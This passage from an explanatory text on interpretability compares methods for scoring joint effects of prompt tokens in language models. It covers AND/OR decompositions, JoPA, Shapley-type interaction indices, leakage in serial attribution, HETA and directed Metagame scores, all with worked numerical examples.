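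Since both lists are complete, any OR rule can be written as a combination of AND rules. Suppose v is 3 when A, B or both are present, and 0 otherwise. The OR list needs only a weight of 3 on the pair. The AND list needs +3 for A, +3 for B and −3 for the pair, so that the effect isn't counted twice when both are present. An OR rule over k tokens takes 2^k − 1 AND rules, which is 1,023 for ten tokens. Likewise, a single AND rule over ten tokens takes 1,023 OR rules.

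*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) shows another way to connect AND and OR weights. Swapping the labels "masked" and "present" turns an OR weight into an AND weight with the opposite sign. This works because "at least one token is present" is false only when all the tokens are masked, which is an AND condition.

How simple a model looks therefore depends partly on whether a researcher describes it with AND or OR interactions. Zhang's group uses both and searches for a short list of interactions. They split every output into two parts, v(S) = v_AND(S) + v_OR(S), and calculate AND weights from one part and OR weights from the other. Each part starts as half of v. The method then adjusts the split for every coalition to minimize the sum of the absolute weights, the same kind of penalty that LASSO uses. Li and Zhang also allow a small error in each reconstructed output,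 for example up to 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(none), which shortens the list further.

This leaves a lot of freedom. For the redundant pair with values 0, 3, 3 and 4, each row of the table reproduces all four values exactly.

| Rules used | A alone | B alone | A AND B | A OR B | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | 3 | 3 | −2 | not used | 8 |
| OR only | 1 | 1 | not used | 2 | 4 |
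| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The penalty is largest for the AND-only list and equal for the other two lists and any mixture of them. In the last row, the pair has an AND weight of +1, but its Möbius coefficient, calculated directly from v, is −2. An AND weight from a mixed list is therefore not a Möbius coefficient, and the two can differ even in sign, so researchers should state which one they report. When the penalty selects a single list, that list has the smallest total weight, but the model's outputs are still compatible with all the others.

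Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, applied this method to open models and scored the log-odds of one next token. In one prompt, "strong" and "spatial" had an AND weight of 0.87 for the next token "variation", which multiplies its odds by about 2.4. "Fly" and "airspace" had an OR weight of −0.53 for "rules", which multiplies its odds by about 0.6 if either word is present. Lou and colleagues interpret OR weights as redundant or substitutable evidence. Other pairs are harder to interpret, such as "virtually" and "virginia", which had an AND weight of 0.19 for the token "min" but don't form a recognisable phrase.

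For efficiency, Lou and colleagues varied only ten randomly chosen meaningful words in each prompt. Ten words allow 2,046 possible AND and OR rules, of which the team typically kept 50 to 150. Qin and colleagues found that the strongest 3% to 5% of rules were enough to reproduce a model's outputs with little error. The question about eggs has 13 words including the options, so 3% of its possible rules is still about 490.

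Random outputs wouldn't normally allow such short lists, so the sparsity reflects some regularity in the models. But the number of rules also depends on the tolerated error, the use of both vocabularies and a cut-off. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), for example, keeps only interactions whose absolute value exceeds a chosen threshold. A statement such as "the model uses 100 interactions" means little unless these choices are stated too.

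### Finding the most important set of tokens

Researchers sometimes use "joint effect" when asking three different questions: which tokens matter most as a set, which tokens interact, and which tokens carry the same information. A method suited to one question can give misleading results for another.

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JoPA*, look for the most important set of prompt tokens. Their example is the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If a researcher masks only "doctor", the model can infer it from "patient", and vice versa. Leave-one-out masking therefore gives both words low scores and, they report, ranks "his" highest. Masking "doctor" and "patient" together removes the topic of the story.

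JoPA searches for the k tokens whose removal lowers the probability of the original response the most:

maximise p(response | full prompt) − p(response | prompt with k tokens masked)

Checking every set quickly becomes impossible. A 100-token prompt has 161,700 sets of three tokens and about 75 million sets of five. JoPA uses a guided random search instead:

1. Start with the full prompt and calculate the gradient of the objective with respect to each token's mask. The size of the gradient is a rough estimate of how much masking that token would matter.
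2. Mask the k tokens with the largest gradients.
3. Pick one unmasked token and one masked token at random. Both draws favour tokens with large gradients.
4. Swap them, so that the first becomes masked and the second returns to the prompt.
5. Run the model to find the new probability of the original response. Keep the swap if the probability fell, and undo it otherwise.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the k masked tokens.

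The search calculates gradients only once, then runs the model on a new masked prompt in each round. In one test, the log-probability of the original response fell from −42.4 after the first round to −69.4 after 50 rounds. It fell to −66.4 when the search started from a random set instead of the one chosen by gradients. The gradients therefore gave the search a better start, but most of the improvement came from the swaps.

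Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, two instruction-tuned models, with k = 3. They used 108 general instructions, 120 technology news items that the model had to simplify and write a headline for, and 100 mental health questions. The table shows how much of its probability a response token keeps on average after masking. A ratio of 1 means masking had no effect, so lower is better. The leave-one-out scores come from Captum.

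| Model | Prompts | Random tokens | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.726 | 0.549 |
| Llama 2 | News | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.817 | 0.604 |
| Llama 2 | Mental health | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.836 | 0.701 |
| Vicuna | Instructions | 0.891 | 0.654 | 0.835 | 0.589 |
| Vicuna | News | 0.891 | 0.376 | 0.821 | 0.317 |
| Vicuna | Mental health | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.941 | 0.783 |

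JoPA did best in every row, as expected, because it searches directly for sets that lower this probability. Its lead over leave-one-out was large only for Llama 2 on news. In the other five rows the lead was between 0.03 and 0.07, so the three tokens with the highest individual scores were almost as good a choice.

A more independent test is to let the model respond again to the masked prompt and compare the meaning of the two responses. Chang and colleagues measured the similarity with embeddings, where 1 means identical. On Llama 2, the similarity was 0.04 to 0.06 lower after JoPA's masking than after leave-one-out, but on Vicuna it was at most 0.01 lower. They suggest that Vicuna is worse at inferring masked words from the rest of the prompt, in which case removing words one at a time would already reveal most of their importance. They didn't test this explanation separately.

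JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 1,170 to 1,807 seconds for Captum, so JoPA was 77 to 125 times faster. Leave-one-out masking needs about 100 runs for a 100-token prompt, and JoPA's own test used 50 rounds, so the masking itself can't account for most of this gap. Chang and colleagues attribute Captum's long running time to its processing of the response one token at a time.

The swap rule can also make JoPA miss redundant pairs, the kind of joint effect that motivated it. Chang and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, the search ends at a set that no single swap can improve, but the best set may be two swaps away. Suppose masking C or D lowers the log-probability of the response by 1 each. Masking A or B alone does nothing, because each makes up for the other, but masking both lowers it by 10. If the search masks C and D, the total drop is 2. Replacing C with A reduces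 the drop to 1, so the rule undoes the swap, and the search never reaches A and B. Starting from gradients may not help, since the gradients of A and B can also be small when each makes up for the other.

### Why an important set need not contain an interaction

A set can be important just because it contains several important tokens. If four tokens independently add 5, 4, 1 and 0.5 to v, the most important pair is the one that adds 5 + 4 = 9, even though its interaction is zero.

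An interacting pair can be the least important pair in a sentence. Suppose "never" and "fails" have the values given earlier in this section, and "impress" adds 4 regardless of the other words. With all three present, v = 2 + 4 = 6.

| Masked words | v after masking | Drop in v | Interaction between the masked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" and "impress" | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| "fails" and "impress" | −1 | 7 | 0 |
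| "never" and "fails" | 4 | 2 | +5 |

A search for the two most important words would return "never" and "impress", which don't interact. "Never" is important because without it "fails" counts against the film, but the search leaves out "fails". "Never" and "fails" are the only pair that interacts, and they rank last because masking both removes the negative effect of "fails" along with the negation.

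To test whether two tokens in a set found by JoPA interact, a researcher can mask each one separately and compare the results with masking both. Chang and colleagues did this informally for "publishing" and "publish" in a prompt about books. Masking either word changed Llama 2's response very little, but masking both changed it substantially, which is consistent with the words being redundant. In another example, they masked "supply", "price" and "demand" together in an economics question, and Llama 2 responded that the question was not coherent. The three words clearly matter as a set, but the example doesn't show whether they interact, because they weren't also masked separately.

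### Which tokens carry the same information

Redundant tokens often have a negative interaction, but a negative interaction doesn't prove that two tokens carry the same information. It can also arise because probability can't exceed 1, as in the previous section's example of an interaction that was negative in probability but positive in log-odds. Tokens that carry the same information can also have a positive interaction. For example, a model might follow an instruction only when the prompt repeats it.

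*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses information theory to measure overlap. From a language model's probabilities, it estimates how much information two premises of an argument give about its claim, and separates the information the premises share from the information they supply only together. It tests 325 combinations of two premises and a claim with Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B. Depending on the model, two premises from the same essay shared 5 to 38 times as much information about the claim as premises from different essays. On average, the premises together also supplied some information that neither gave alone.

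A pair can have both overlap and synergy, but a pairwise difference gives only synergy minus overlap. Suppose two premises each give 3 bits of information about a claim. Two of those bits are the same in both premises, and together the premises give 2 more bits that neither gives alone. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 bits. The pairwise difference is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0, the same as for two premises with no overlap or synergy.

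## Pairwise scores and the leakage of joint effects into single-token scores

A prompt of n tokens has 2ⁿ Möbius coefficients. For a 300-token prompt, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to compute or read. Scoring only single tokens and pairs reduces the number to 45,150. An interaction index produces this kind of shorter list. The researcher chooses a maximum order, which is the size of the largest group that can have its own score, and the index assigns the coefficients of larger groups to smaller ones. Different indices do this in different ways, so they can give the same pair in the same prompt different scores. An index can also give a single token a score for an effect that the token has only in combination with others.

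### Five interaction indices

The indices build on the pairwise difference, calculated with a set T of other tokens left in the prompt:

Δ(A, B | T) = v(T, A, B) − v(T, A) − v(T, B) + v(T)

When T is empty, this is the pair's Möbius coefficient. Otherwise, it also includes the coefficient of every larger group made up of A, B and tokens from T. The formula extends to sets of any size using alternating signs. For a single token, it gives the token's marginal effect. At the maximum order, each index below is a weighted average of Δ over contexts T, so much of the disagreement between the indices comes from their weights.

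The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens defined in 1999, extends the random orderings behind the Shapley value. To score A and B, glue them together so that they return to the prompt at the same moment. Then restore all the tokens in random order, and calculate Δ(A, B | T) with T as the tokens already restored when the pair comes up. The index is the average over all orders. For a set S of any size, this gives

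SII(S) = Σ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! × Δ(S | T)

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain none of the tokens in S. For a single token, this is the Shapley value. The index keeps a recursive property: the score of A and B equals A's Shapley value when B is always present, minus A's Shapley value when B is always masked. However, the scores don't add up to the total effect of the prompt. The single-token scores alone already add up to v(N) − v(none), and the pairs come on top.

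The Banzhaf interaction index, also from Grabisch and Roubens, is the plain average of Δ(S | T) over all contexts. In a 300-token prompt, almost all contexts for a pair keep between 120 and 180 of the other 298 tokens, so the index mostly describes prompts with about half their tokens masked. The Shapley interaction index instead gives every context size the same total weight. The Banzhaf index keeps the recursive property, and if a researcher treats two tokens as one unit, the unit's score is the sum of their separate scores. This is convenient when the tokenizer has split a word such as "Palm" in two. Shapley values don't add up this way. If three tokens add 1 to v only when all are present, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, but merging two of them gives a unit worth 1/2 instead of 2/3. Banzhaf scores, however, don't add up to the total effect.

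Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, correct the total with what they call n-Shapley values. At maximum order 2, each pair keeps its Shapley interaction index, and each token's score is its Shapley value minus half the scores of all the pairs it belongs to:

score(i) = φ(i) − ½ Σ SII(i, j), summed over all other tokens j

All the scores then add up to v(N) − v(none), and splitting each pair's score equally between its two tokens gives back the ordinary Shapley values. Higher maximum orders need further corrections, whose sizes come from the Bernoulli numbers.

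The Shapley-Taylor index, described in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019), gives each set below the maximum order only its own Möbius coefficient. Sets at the maximum order also get an equal share of the coefficient of each larger group that contains them. At maximum order 2, a token's score is its pure single-token effect, while each pair in a four-token group gets 1/6 of the group's coefficient. The scores add up to the total effect. The name refers to the Taylor series, which uses exact derivatives at a starting point up to some order and puts everything else into a remainder.

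Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the problem as one of fitting, much as LIME does for single tokens. They look for scores that predict the output on any coalition S when you add up the scores of all the tokens and pairs within S. Faith-Shap minimises

Σ μ(S) × [v(S) − sum of the scores of all scored sets within S]²

with weights μ(S) proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]. The weights are infinite for the empty and full prompts, so the fit is exact there and the scores add up to the total effect. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other weights give an index with four standard properties: the scores add up to the total effect, tokens with identical roles get equal scores, a token with no effect gets zero, and adding two value functions adds their scores. At maximum order 1, Faith-Shap gives the Shapley values. Giving every coalition equal weight instead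 produces the Faith-Banzhaf index, which has the smallest average squared error over all coalitions but may miss the output on the full prompt.

### A three-word effect described in pairs

For the phrase "take it easy" from the previous section, v is 1 when all three words are present and 0 otherwise. The triple's coefficient is 1 and all the others are 0. At maximum order 2, no index scores the triple, so each must distribute the 1 among single words and pairs.

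| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.25 |
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley-Taylor scores come from restoring the words in random order. For each pair, T is the set of words that come before both words in the pair. The pair "take" and "it" has a difference of 1 if "easy" comes before both, and 0 otherwise. "Easy" comes first in a third of all orders, so the pair gets 1/3. Each single word gets its Möbius coefficient, which is 0.

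The three words have identical roles, so Faith-Shap gives each word the same score s and each pair the same score p. The fit must be exact on the full phrase, so 3s + 3p = 1. The true v of every one-word and two-word coalition is 0, and with three tokens these coalitions all have the same weight, so Faith-Shap minimises s² + (2s + p)². Substituting p = 1/3 − s gives s² + (s + 1/3)², which is smallest at s = −1/6, so p = 1/2.

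The two sets of scores imply different outputs for partly masked phrases, and neither gets them all right:

| Words present | True v | Sum of Shapley-Taylor scores | Sum of Faith-Shap scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Masking any one word of "take it easy" removes the effect completely, so no single word or pair has any effect on its own. The Shapley-Taylor scores nevertheless imply that "take it" carries a third of the meaning without "easy". The Faith-Shap scores imply that each word alone counts slightly against the meaning and that each pair makes up for it with strong synergy. Faith-Shap has half the total squared error of Shapley-Taylor here (1/6 compared with 1/3), but it achieves this by assigning effects to single words that have none.

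A reader can't detect the mistake from the scores alone, because a model in which three separate pairs each add 1/3 would get exactly the same Shapley-Taylor scores as this one. Bordt and von Luxburg make the same point about n-Shapley values, where different functions can share the same scores whenever the maximum order is smaller than the number of inputs.

Raising the maximum order to 3 solves the problem for this phrase, because all three indices that add up to the total then give 1 to the triple and 0 to everything else. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all equal the Möbius coefficients whenever no interaction involves more tokens than the maximum order. So if a pair's score changes when researchers raise the maximum order from 2 to 3, the prompt must contain interactions among three or more tokens. Such interactions can exist even when n-Shapley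 and Faith-Shap agree. At maximum order 2, the two indices coincide for the three-word phrase, but for a similar four-word effect, n-Shapley gives each pair 1/3 and each word −1/4, while Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5.

### Exact single-token scores or a better overall fit

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for exact lower-order scores with an example in which each of three features adds 1 by itself and all three together add an extra c. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3. The n-Shapley formula gives each feature 1 − c/6 (the paper prints 1 − c/3, which doesn't follow from its formula). With c = 12, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap both give every feature −1, although each one raises the output when added alone.

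They also object to the Shapley interaction index because it inflates joint effects. If ten tokens add 1 to v only when all are present, each of the 45 pairs gets 1/9, for a total of 5. In other cases, a pair's score can be 0 despite a joint effect. Suppose a model refuses a request when at least two of three suspicious words are present. The difference for a pair is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 with the third word masked and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 with it present. The index weights the two contexts equally, so the pair's score is 0, even though any pair triggers a refusal. Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0 and each word 1/3, as if the words acted independently. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each word 0.

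Tsai and colleagues respond with an example that favours Faith-Shap. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, but each pair reduces the output by 0.2 through poor cooperation, so a group of k people produces k − 0.2 × k(k − 1)/2 when k is at least 2. One person alone produces nothing, so Shapley-Taylor gives everyone an individual score of 0. The whole group also produces 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, so the pair scores, which are all equal, must be 0 too, even though a group of five produces 3. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the formula.

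The disagreement is about what a single-token score should mean. If a researcher wants to know what a word does alone, only the Möbius coefficient and Shapley-Taylor measure this at maximum order 2. If the goal is to predict the model's output on new maskings, Faith-Shap is the better choice, but its single-token scores are coefficients in a fitted equation, not effects observable by restoring one token. The choice is harder for language models because a pure single-token effect depends on a prompt with almost everything masked, where an instruction-tuned model's output is least informative. Shapley-Taylor takes all its single-token scores from such prompts, while Faith-Shap also uses prompts with less masking.

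Dhamdhere and colleagues tested their index on a small convolutional network that classified film reviews. In a review saying that fans of detective stories "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captured the negation was 0.778 of the total change in the output. The interaction between "A" and "crisp" was harder to predict from grammar. "Crisp" counted for more when the review began with "A crisp", and the interaction was 0.48 of the total change, although "A" had almost no effect by itself. To save computation, they used integrated gradients to pick a few influential words and looked for interactions only among those. This can miss pairs whose members both have low single-token scores.

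Noise can also create false lower-order effects. Bordt and von Luxburg estimated the scores of artificial ten-input functions that each contained only one joint effect. With too few samples, the estimates for a three-way effect included spurious effects of smaller groups, which disappeared as they added samples. They could reliably detect a seven-way effect, but measuring its size would have taken an impractical number of samples. Estimates of v from sampled responses should have the same problem.

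### Applying an attribution method to its own output

There is another route to pairwise scores that seems simpler. An attribution method explains a function, and the score it gives token i is itself a function of the prompt. So a researcher can apply the method again, this time to the score, and find out how much each token contributed to it. These are called serial methods. The part of token i's score that the second step attributes to i is supposed to be its own effect, and the part attributed to j is supposed to be an interaction. The serial Shapley value applies the Shapley value twice. Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues introduced in 2021, apply integrated gradients twice. (A Hessian is the table of a function's second derivatives.)

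Serial methods have a flaw that doesn't depend on large groups. Even with only two tokens, they report part of the interaction as single-token effects. This is leakage. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* demonstrates it with the function

f = x₁ + x₁x₂²

where x₁ and x₂ represent two tokens, each simplified to one number, and masking a token sets its number to 0. Write I for the joint term x₁x₂². With only token 1 present, f = x₁. With only token 2 present, f = 0. With both, f = x₁ + I. The Möbius coefficients are therefore x₁ for token 1, 0 for token 2 and I for the pair.

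The serial Shapley value goes wrong as follows:

1. Calculate the ordinary Shapley values. Token 1 adds x₁ if restored first and x₁ + I if restored second, so its Shapley value is x₁ + I/2. Token 2 adds 0 or I, so its Shapley value is I/2.
2. Treat token 1's score, x₁ + I/2, as the new function to explain. It equals x₁ when only token 1 is present, 0 when only token 2 is present and x₁ + I/2 when both are.
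3. Apply the Shapley value to this function. Token 1 adds x₁ if restored first and x₁ + I/2 if restored second. The average is x₁ + I/4, which the method reports as token 1's own effect. Token 2 adds 0 or I/2, so it gets I/4.
4. Do the same with token 2's score, I/2. Each token gets I/4, so the method reports I/4 as token 2's own effect.

The two cross terms add up to I/2, which is half of the interaction. The other half leaks into the single-token effects because masking token 1 in step 3 removes both x₁ and token 1's share of the joint term, and the method cannot separate the two.

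Integrated Hessians have the same problem but divide the joint term differently. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 split this term so that token 1 gets x₁ × ∫₀¹ (αx₂)² dα = I/3 and token 2 gets x₂ × ∫₀¹ 2(αx₁)(αx₂) dα = 2I/3. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that, in general, integrated gradients divide a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, which here are 1 and 2.

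Token 1's score is therefore x₁ + I/3. Applying the method again leaves x₁ with token 1 and splits I/3 between the two tokens, with I/9 going to token 1 and 2I/9 to token 2. The method therefore reports x₁ + I/9 as token 1's own effect. Token 2's score of 2I/3 splits into 2I/9 for token 1 and 4I/9 for token 2. Adding the cross terms gives an interaction of 4I/9, so more than half of the true interaction has leaked into the tokens' own effects.

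The last column shows the three scores in the same order for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, which make I = 9 and f = 10.

| Method | Token 1's own effect | Token 2's own effect | Interaction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial Shapley | x₁ + I/4 | I/4 | I/2 | 3.25, 2.25, 4.5 |
| Integrated Hessians | x₁ + I/9 | 4I/9 | 4I/9 | 2, 4, 4 |
| Möbius, Shapley-Taylor | x₁ | 0 | I | 1, 0, 9 |

All three rows add up to 10, so checking the total doesn't reveal the leakage. Token 2 has no effect of its own, but integrated Hessians assigns it one twice as large as token 1's.

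Leakage can also reverse the sign of a word's own effect. The pair "never" and "fails" from the previous section had coefficients of −1, −2 and +5. The serial Shapley value adds a quarter of the interaction to each word, giving own effects of +0.25 and −0.75 and an interaction of +2.5. Pairwise scores were meant to separate own effects from joint ones, but here "never" appears to favour the film slightly on its own, although restoring it alone lowers v by 1.

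The example function is relevant to language models despite its simplicity. Any function that equals its Taylor series is a sum of products like this one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the way a method divides each product determines its scores for the whole function, provided the method is additive and behaves continuously as more terms of the series are included.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* also found leakage in a real network, a small transformer trained to add integers. Integrated Hessians detected the interaction between a minus sign and the 5 that followed it, but also gave the minus sign an effect of its own. That effect should have been zero, because a minus sign alone doesn't determine any number.

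### How Sum of Powers removes the leakage

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn partly fix this leakage in serial methods. They calculate the Möbius coefficients of all single tokens and pairs, subtract them from the function, and apply the serial method only to the remainder. This stops two-token interactions from leaking into single-token scores. But three-token interactions stay in the remainder, and the serial method still divides each one among its three tokens and their three pairs. For the product x₁x₂x₃, each token gets 1/9 of the effect and each pair gets 2/9.

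Their other method, Sum of Powers, prevents leakage at every size. Each token's own effect is its Möbius coefficient. For the interactions, the method keeps token i in the prompt and measures how much its integrated-gradients score changes when token j returns:

change(j, i) = average over T of [IG(i) with T, i and j present − IG(i) with T and i present]

The contexts T come from the remaining tokens, with Shapley weights. The interaction of the pair is change(j, i) + change(i, j).

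In the example, token 1's integrated-gradients score goes from x₁ when token 2 is masked to x₁ + I/3 when both are present, a change of I/3. Token 2's score goes from 0 to 2I/3 when token 1 is restored. The interaction is the sum of the two changes, I/3 + 2I/3 = I, and the own effects are x₁ and 0. The leakage disappears because token i stays in the prompt throughout the second step. Its own effect (x₁ for token 1) is therefore in both scores and cancels out, leaving only the part that depends on token j. The next section covers meta-attributions, which apply the same idea to any attribution method and report the two directions separately.

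At maximum order 2, Sum of Powers still divides the joint effects of larger groups among pairs. For x₁x₂x₃, it gives each pair 1/3, the same as Shapley-Taylor. For x₁x₂²x₃, Shapley-Taylor again gives each pair 1/3, but Sum of Powers gives 3/8 to each pair that includes token 2 and 1/4 to the pair without it. This sensitivity to exponents is an advantage if the exponents reflect something real about the model. With text, however, they describe what happens as token embeddings shrink towards a baseline, and these partly shrunken embeddings don't occur in real prompts.

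### Second derivatives in language models

Integrated Hessians are hard to use on large networks. They need second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in networks with the common ReLU activation function because those networks are piecewise linear. Language models with smooth activation functions avoid this problem, but for 512 tokens with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, the Hessian has about 4.4 trillion entries.

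Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives without computing the full Hessian. Their method, published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, scores how much each earlier token i contributed to one generated token:

score(i) = M(i) × [β S(i) + γ K(i)]

M(i) measures how much information can flow from token i to the position that generates the target. It traces attention through the layers, includes only routes that end at that position, and accounts for the size of the value vectors. M sums to 1 across all tokens and is 0 for any token with no route to the target.

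S(i) measures curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient of the target's log-probability changes as token i's embedding changes. HETA estimates it by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s, which doesn't require storing the whole Hessian. K(i) is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without token i masked, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. Pramanik and colleagues set β and γ to 0.5.

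S includes curvature because a token can matter even where the gradient is zero. But the paper's example, a ReLU unit that is switched off, doesn't support this well, because the second derivative is zero there too and S would miss the token just as the gradient does.

The HETA experiments used GPT-J 6B, Phi-3-Medium 14B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 3B. Of the four versions listed, only Phi-3 is instruction-tuned. The nine competing methods included integrated gradients, ContextCite, attention rollout and ReAgent, which was designed for generative models. On a test of long-range word associations with Phi-3, HETA reached 10.8 on Soft-NC, which measures how the output changes when the input is perturbed according to each method's scores. None of the other nine methods scored above 2.15.

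HETA's lead was much smaller on a more familiar test, which deletes the highest-scoring tokens and measures the drop in the answer's probability. For GPT-J, HETA scored 0.60, against 0.59 for GiLOT (a method missing from the main comparison) and 0.52 for integrated gradients. On the matching insertion test, HETA scored 0.51 and GiLOT 0.49. HETA's fivefold lead on Soft-NC almost disappears on these tests, which suggests that much of its advantage depends on how Soft-NC works.

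The results on a third measure don't match its definition. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs that each combine an irrelevant story passage with a science passage containing the answer to a question. They scale all scores to add up to 1, then subtract the story's total from the total for the relevant science tokens. HETA's scores are never negative, so the result can't exceed 1, but the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10.

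Curvature also contributed less than the other two components. In a test that swapped internal values between contexts, at least one of HETA's top five tokens came from the correct evidence in 86% of cases, averaged over the four models. This fell to 77% without curvature, 73% without the KL term and 70% without the information-flow term. Accuracy at identifying the words that supported an answer also fell least without curvature and most without the information-flow term.

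On one A100 graphics processor, HETA took 1,230 seconds to score 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens with GPT-J. A faster version approximates the Hessian and splits the input into overlapping windows of 512 tokens. It took 580 seconds, and the deletion score fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Windowing makes sense for single-token scores, but it can't measure the joint effect of two tokens that never share a window.

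HETA returns one score per token and doesn't identify interacting pairs. Because no score is negative, the reader also can't tell whether a token supports or opposes the response.

The Hessian contains pairwise information in the blocks that describe how changing one token's embedding alters the gradient for another's. But HETA's formula and published algorithm use only the block that relates each token to itself. For the function x₁x₂, a pure interaction, both of these blocks are zero, so S is zero too. A theoretical appendix instead defines S as a sum over all the blocks in a token's row. That version would detect the interaction in x₁x₂, but the sum would not show which other token was involved.

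## Directed interactions and the Gemma 3 study

The pairwise interaction between "never" and "fails" is a single number, so it can't show which word changes the other. A directed interaction replaces it with two numbers, one for how much "never" changes the attribution of "fails" and one for the reverse. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Fumagalli and Biecek, May 2026) proposes a way to derive such scores from any attribution method, called the Metagame, and applies it to eight of Google's Gemma 3 language models. The Metagame avoids the leakage of the serial methods, but the direction of its scores is harder to interpret.

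### How the Metagame works

The researcher chooses an attribution method and a target token i, then does the following:

1. Keep token i in the prompt, mask some of the other tokens, and calculate the attribution of i.
2. Repeat this with other sets of tokens masked. The results define a new game. Its players are the other n − 1 tokens, and the value of a coalition S is φᵢ(S, i), the attribution of i when only i and the tokens in S are present.
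3. Give each token j its Shapley value in this game. This is the meta-attribution j → i, the influence of j on the attribution of i.

Written as a formula, this is

(j → i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! × [φᵢ(S, i, j) − φᵢ(S, i)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain neither i nor j. Token i's own effect is φᵢ(i), its attribution when it is the only token present.

The scores for a target token add up to its ordinary attribution, because Shapley values add up to the game's value with every player present minus its value with none. With every player present, the value is the attribution of i in the full prompt. With none, it is i's own effect. Therefore

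φᵢ = own effect of i + Σ (j → i), summed over all other tokens j

This makes the results easier to read than a full list of pairs. A 300-token prompt has 44,850 pairs, but a reader can start from the usual single-token scores, pick one that looks surprising, and see how the other 299 tokens contributed to it.

The previous section's function was f = x₁ + x₁x₂², and I denotes its joint term, x₁x₂². For this function, Sum of Powers added two changes in integrated-gradients scores, I/3 for token 1 and 2I/3 for token 2. Meta-IG (the Metagame applied to integrated gradients) reports them separately, the first as 2 → 1 and the second as 1 → 2. The table compares Meta-IG with two other versions. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at the actual input by the input.

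| Underlying method | Token 1's own effect | Token 2's own effect | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | x₁ | 0 | I/2 | I/2 | x₁ + I |
| Integrated gradients | x₁ | 0 | I/3 | 2I/3 | x₁ + I |
| Gradient × input | x₁ | 0 | I | 2I | x₁ + 3I |

All three versions keep the joint term out of the tokens' own effects, but they divide it differently, and the last one also triples its size. Gradient × input scores don't add up to the output, and this error carries through the Metagame.

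### Does the direction come from the model?

The Shapley version, Meta-Shapley, has no direction. In a group of k tokens with Möbius coefficient c, the ordinary Shapley value gives each token c/k. The Metagame then splits token i's share equally among the other k − 1 tokens, so j → i receives c / (k(k − 1)), the same as i → j. Shapley-Taylor at maximum order 2 gives the pair twice as much, so each Meta-Shapley score is exactly half the pair's Shapley-Taylor score. For "take it easy", where the triple had a coefficient of 1, all six directed scores are 1/6 and each pair's Shapley-Taylor score is 1/3.

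The direction here therefore comes from whatever else the underlying method uses, not from the outputs on masked prompts. With integrated gradients, that is the model's behaviour when token embeddings are partly faded towards the baseline. Suppose a second network represents token 2 by z = x₂² and computes x₁ + x₁z. It gives the same output as the first network on every masked prompt, but Meta-IG now splits the joint term evenly instead of into one third and two thirds. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists the dependence on a baseline and the assumption of a straight path among the drawbacks of integrated gradients, and both also affect the direction. If token 2 faded more slowly than token 1, so that x₂² shrank at the same rate as x₁, the split would again be even.

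With relevance propagation, the direction of an interaction can depend on the order in which a network does its calculations, even when that order never affects the output. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 in the first section, the scores were 6, 6 and 12 in a network that multiplies the first two inputs first, but 12, 6 and 6 in one that starts with the last two. Masking any input makes the product zero, so the Metagame splits each input's attribution equally between the other two inputs. In the first network, the first input's influence on the third is 6 and the reverse is 3. In the second network, these values are swapped, so the direction reverses.

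A researcher who wants to know how a network computes its answer may care about the order of its operations, so this isn't necessarily a flaw. But for a researcher who wants to know how words affect the response, a larger score in one direction does not establish that one word modifies the other. Comparing directions across methods is also difficult. Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) point out that gradients, relevance propagation and the special rules for transformers have lacked a shared framework for comparing their backward calculations, and propose one in *A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework*.

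### A transformer that adds integers

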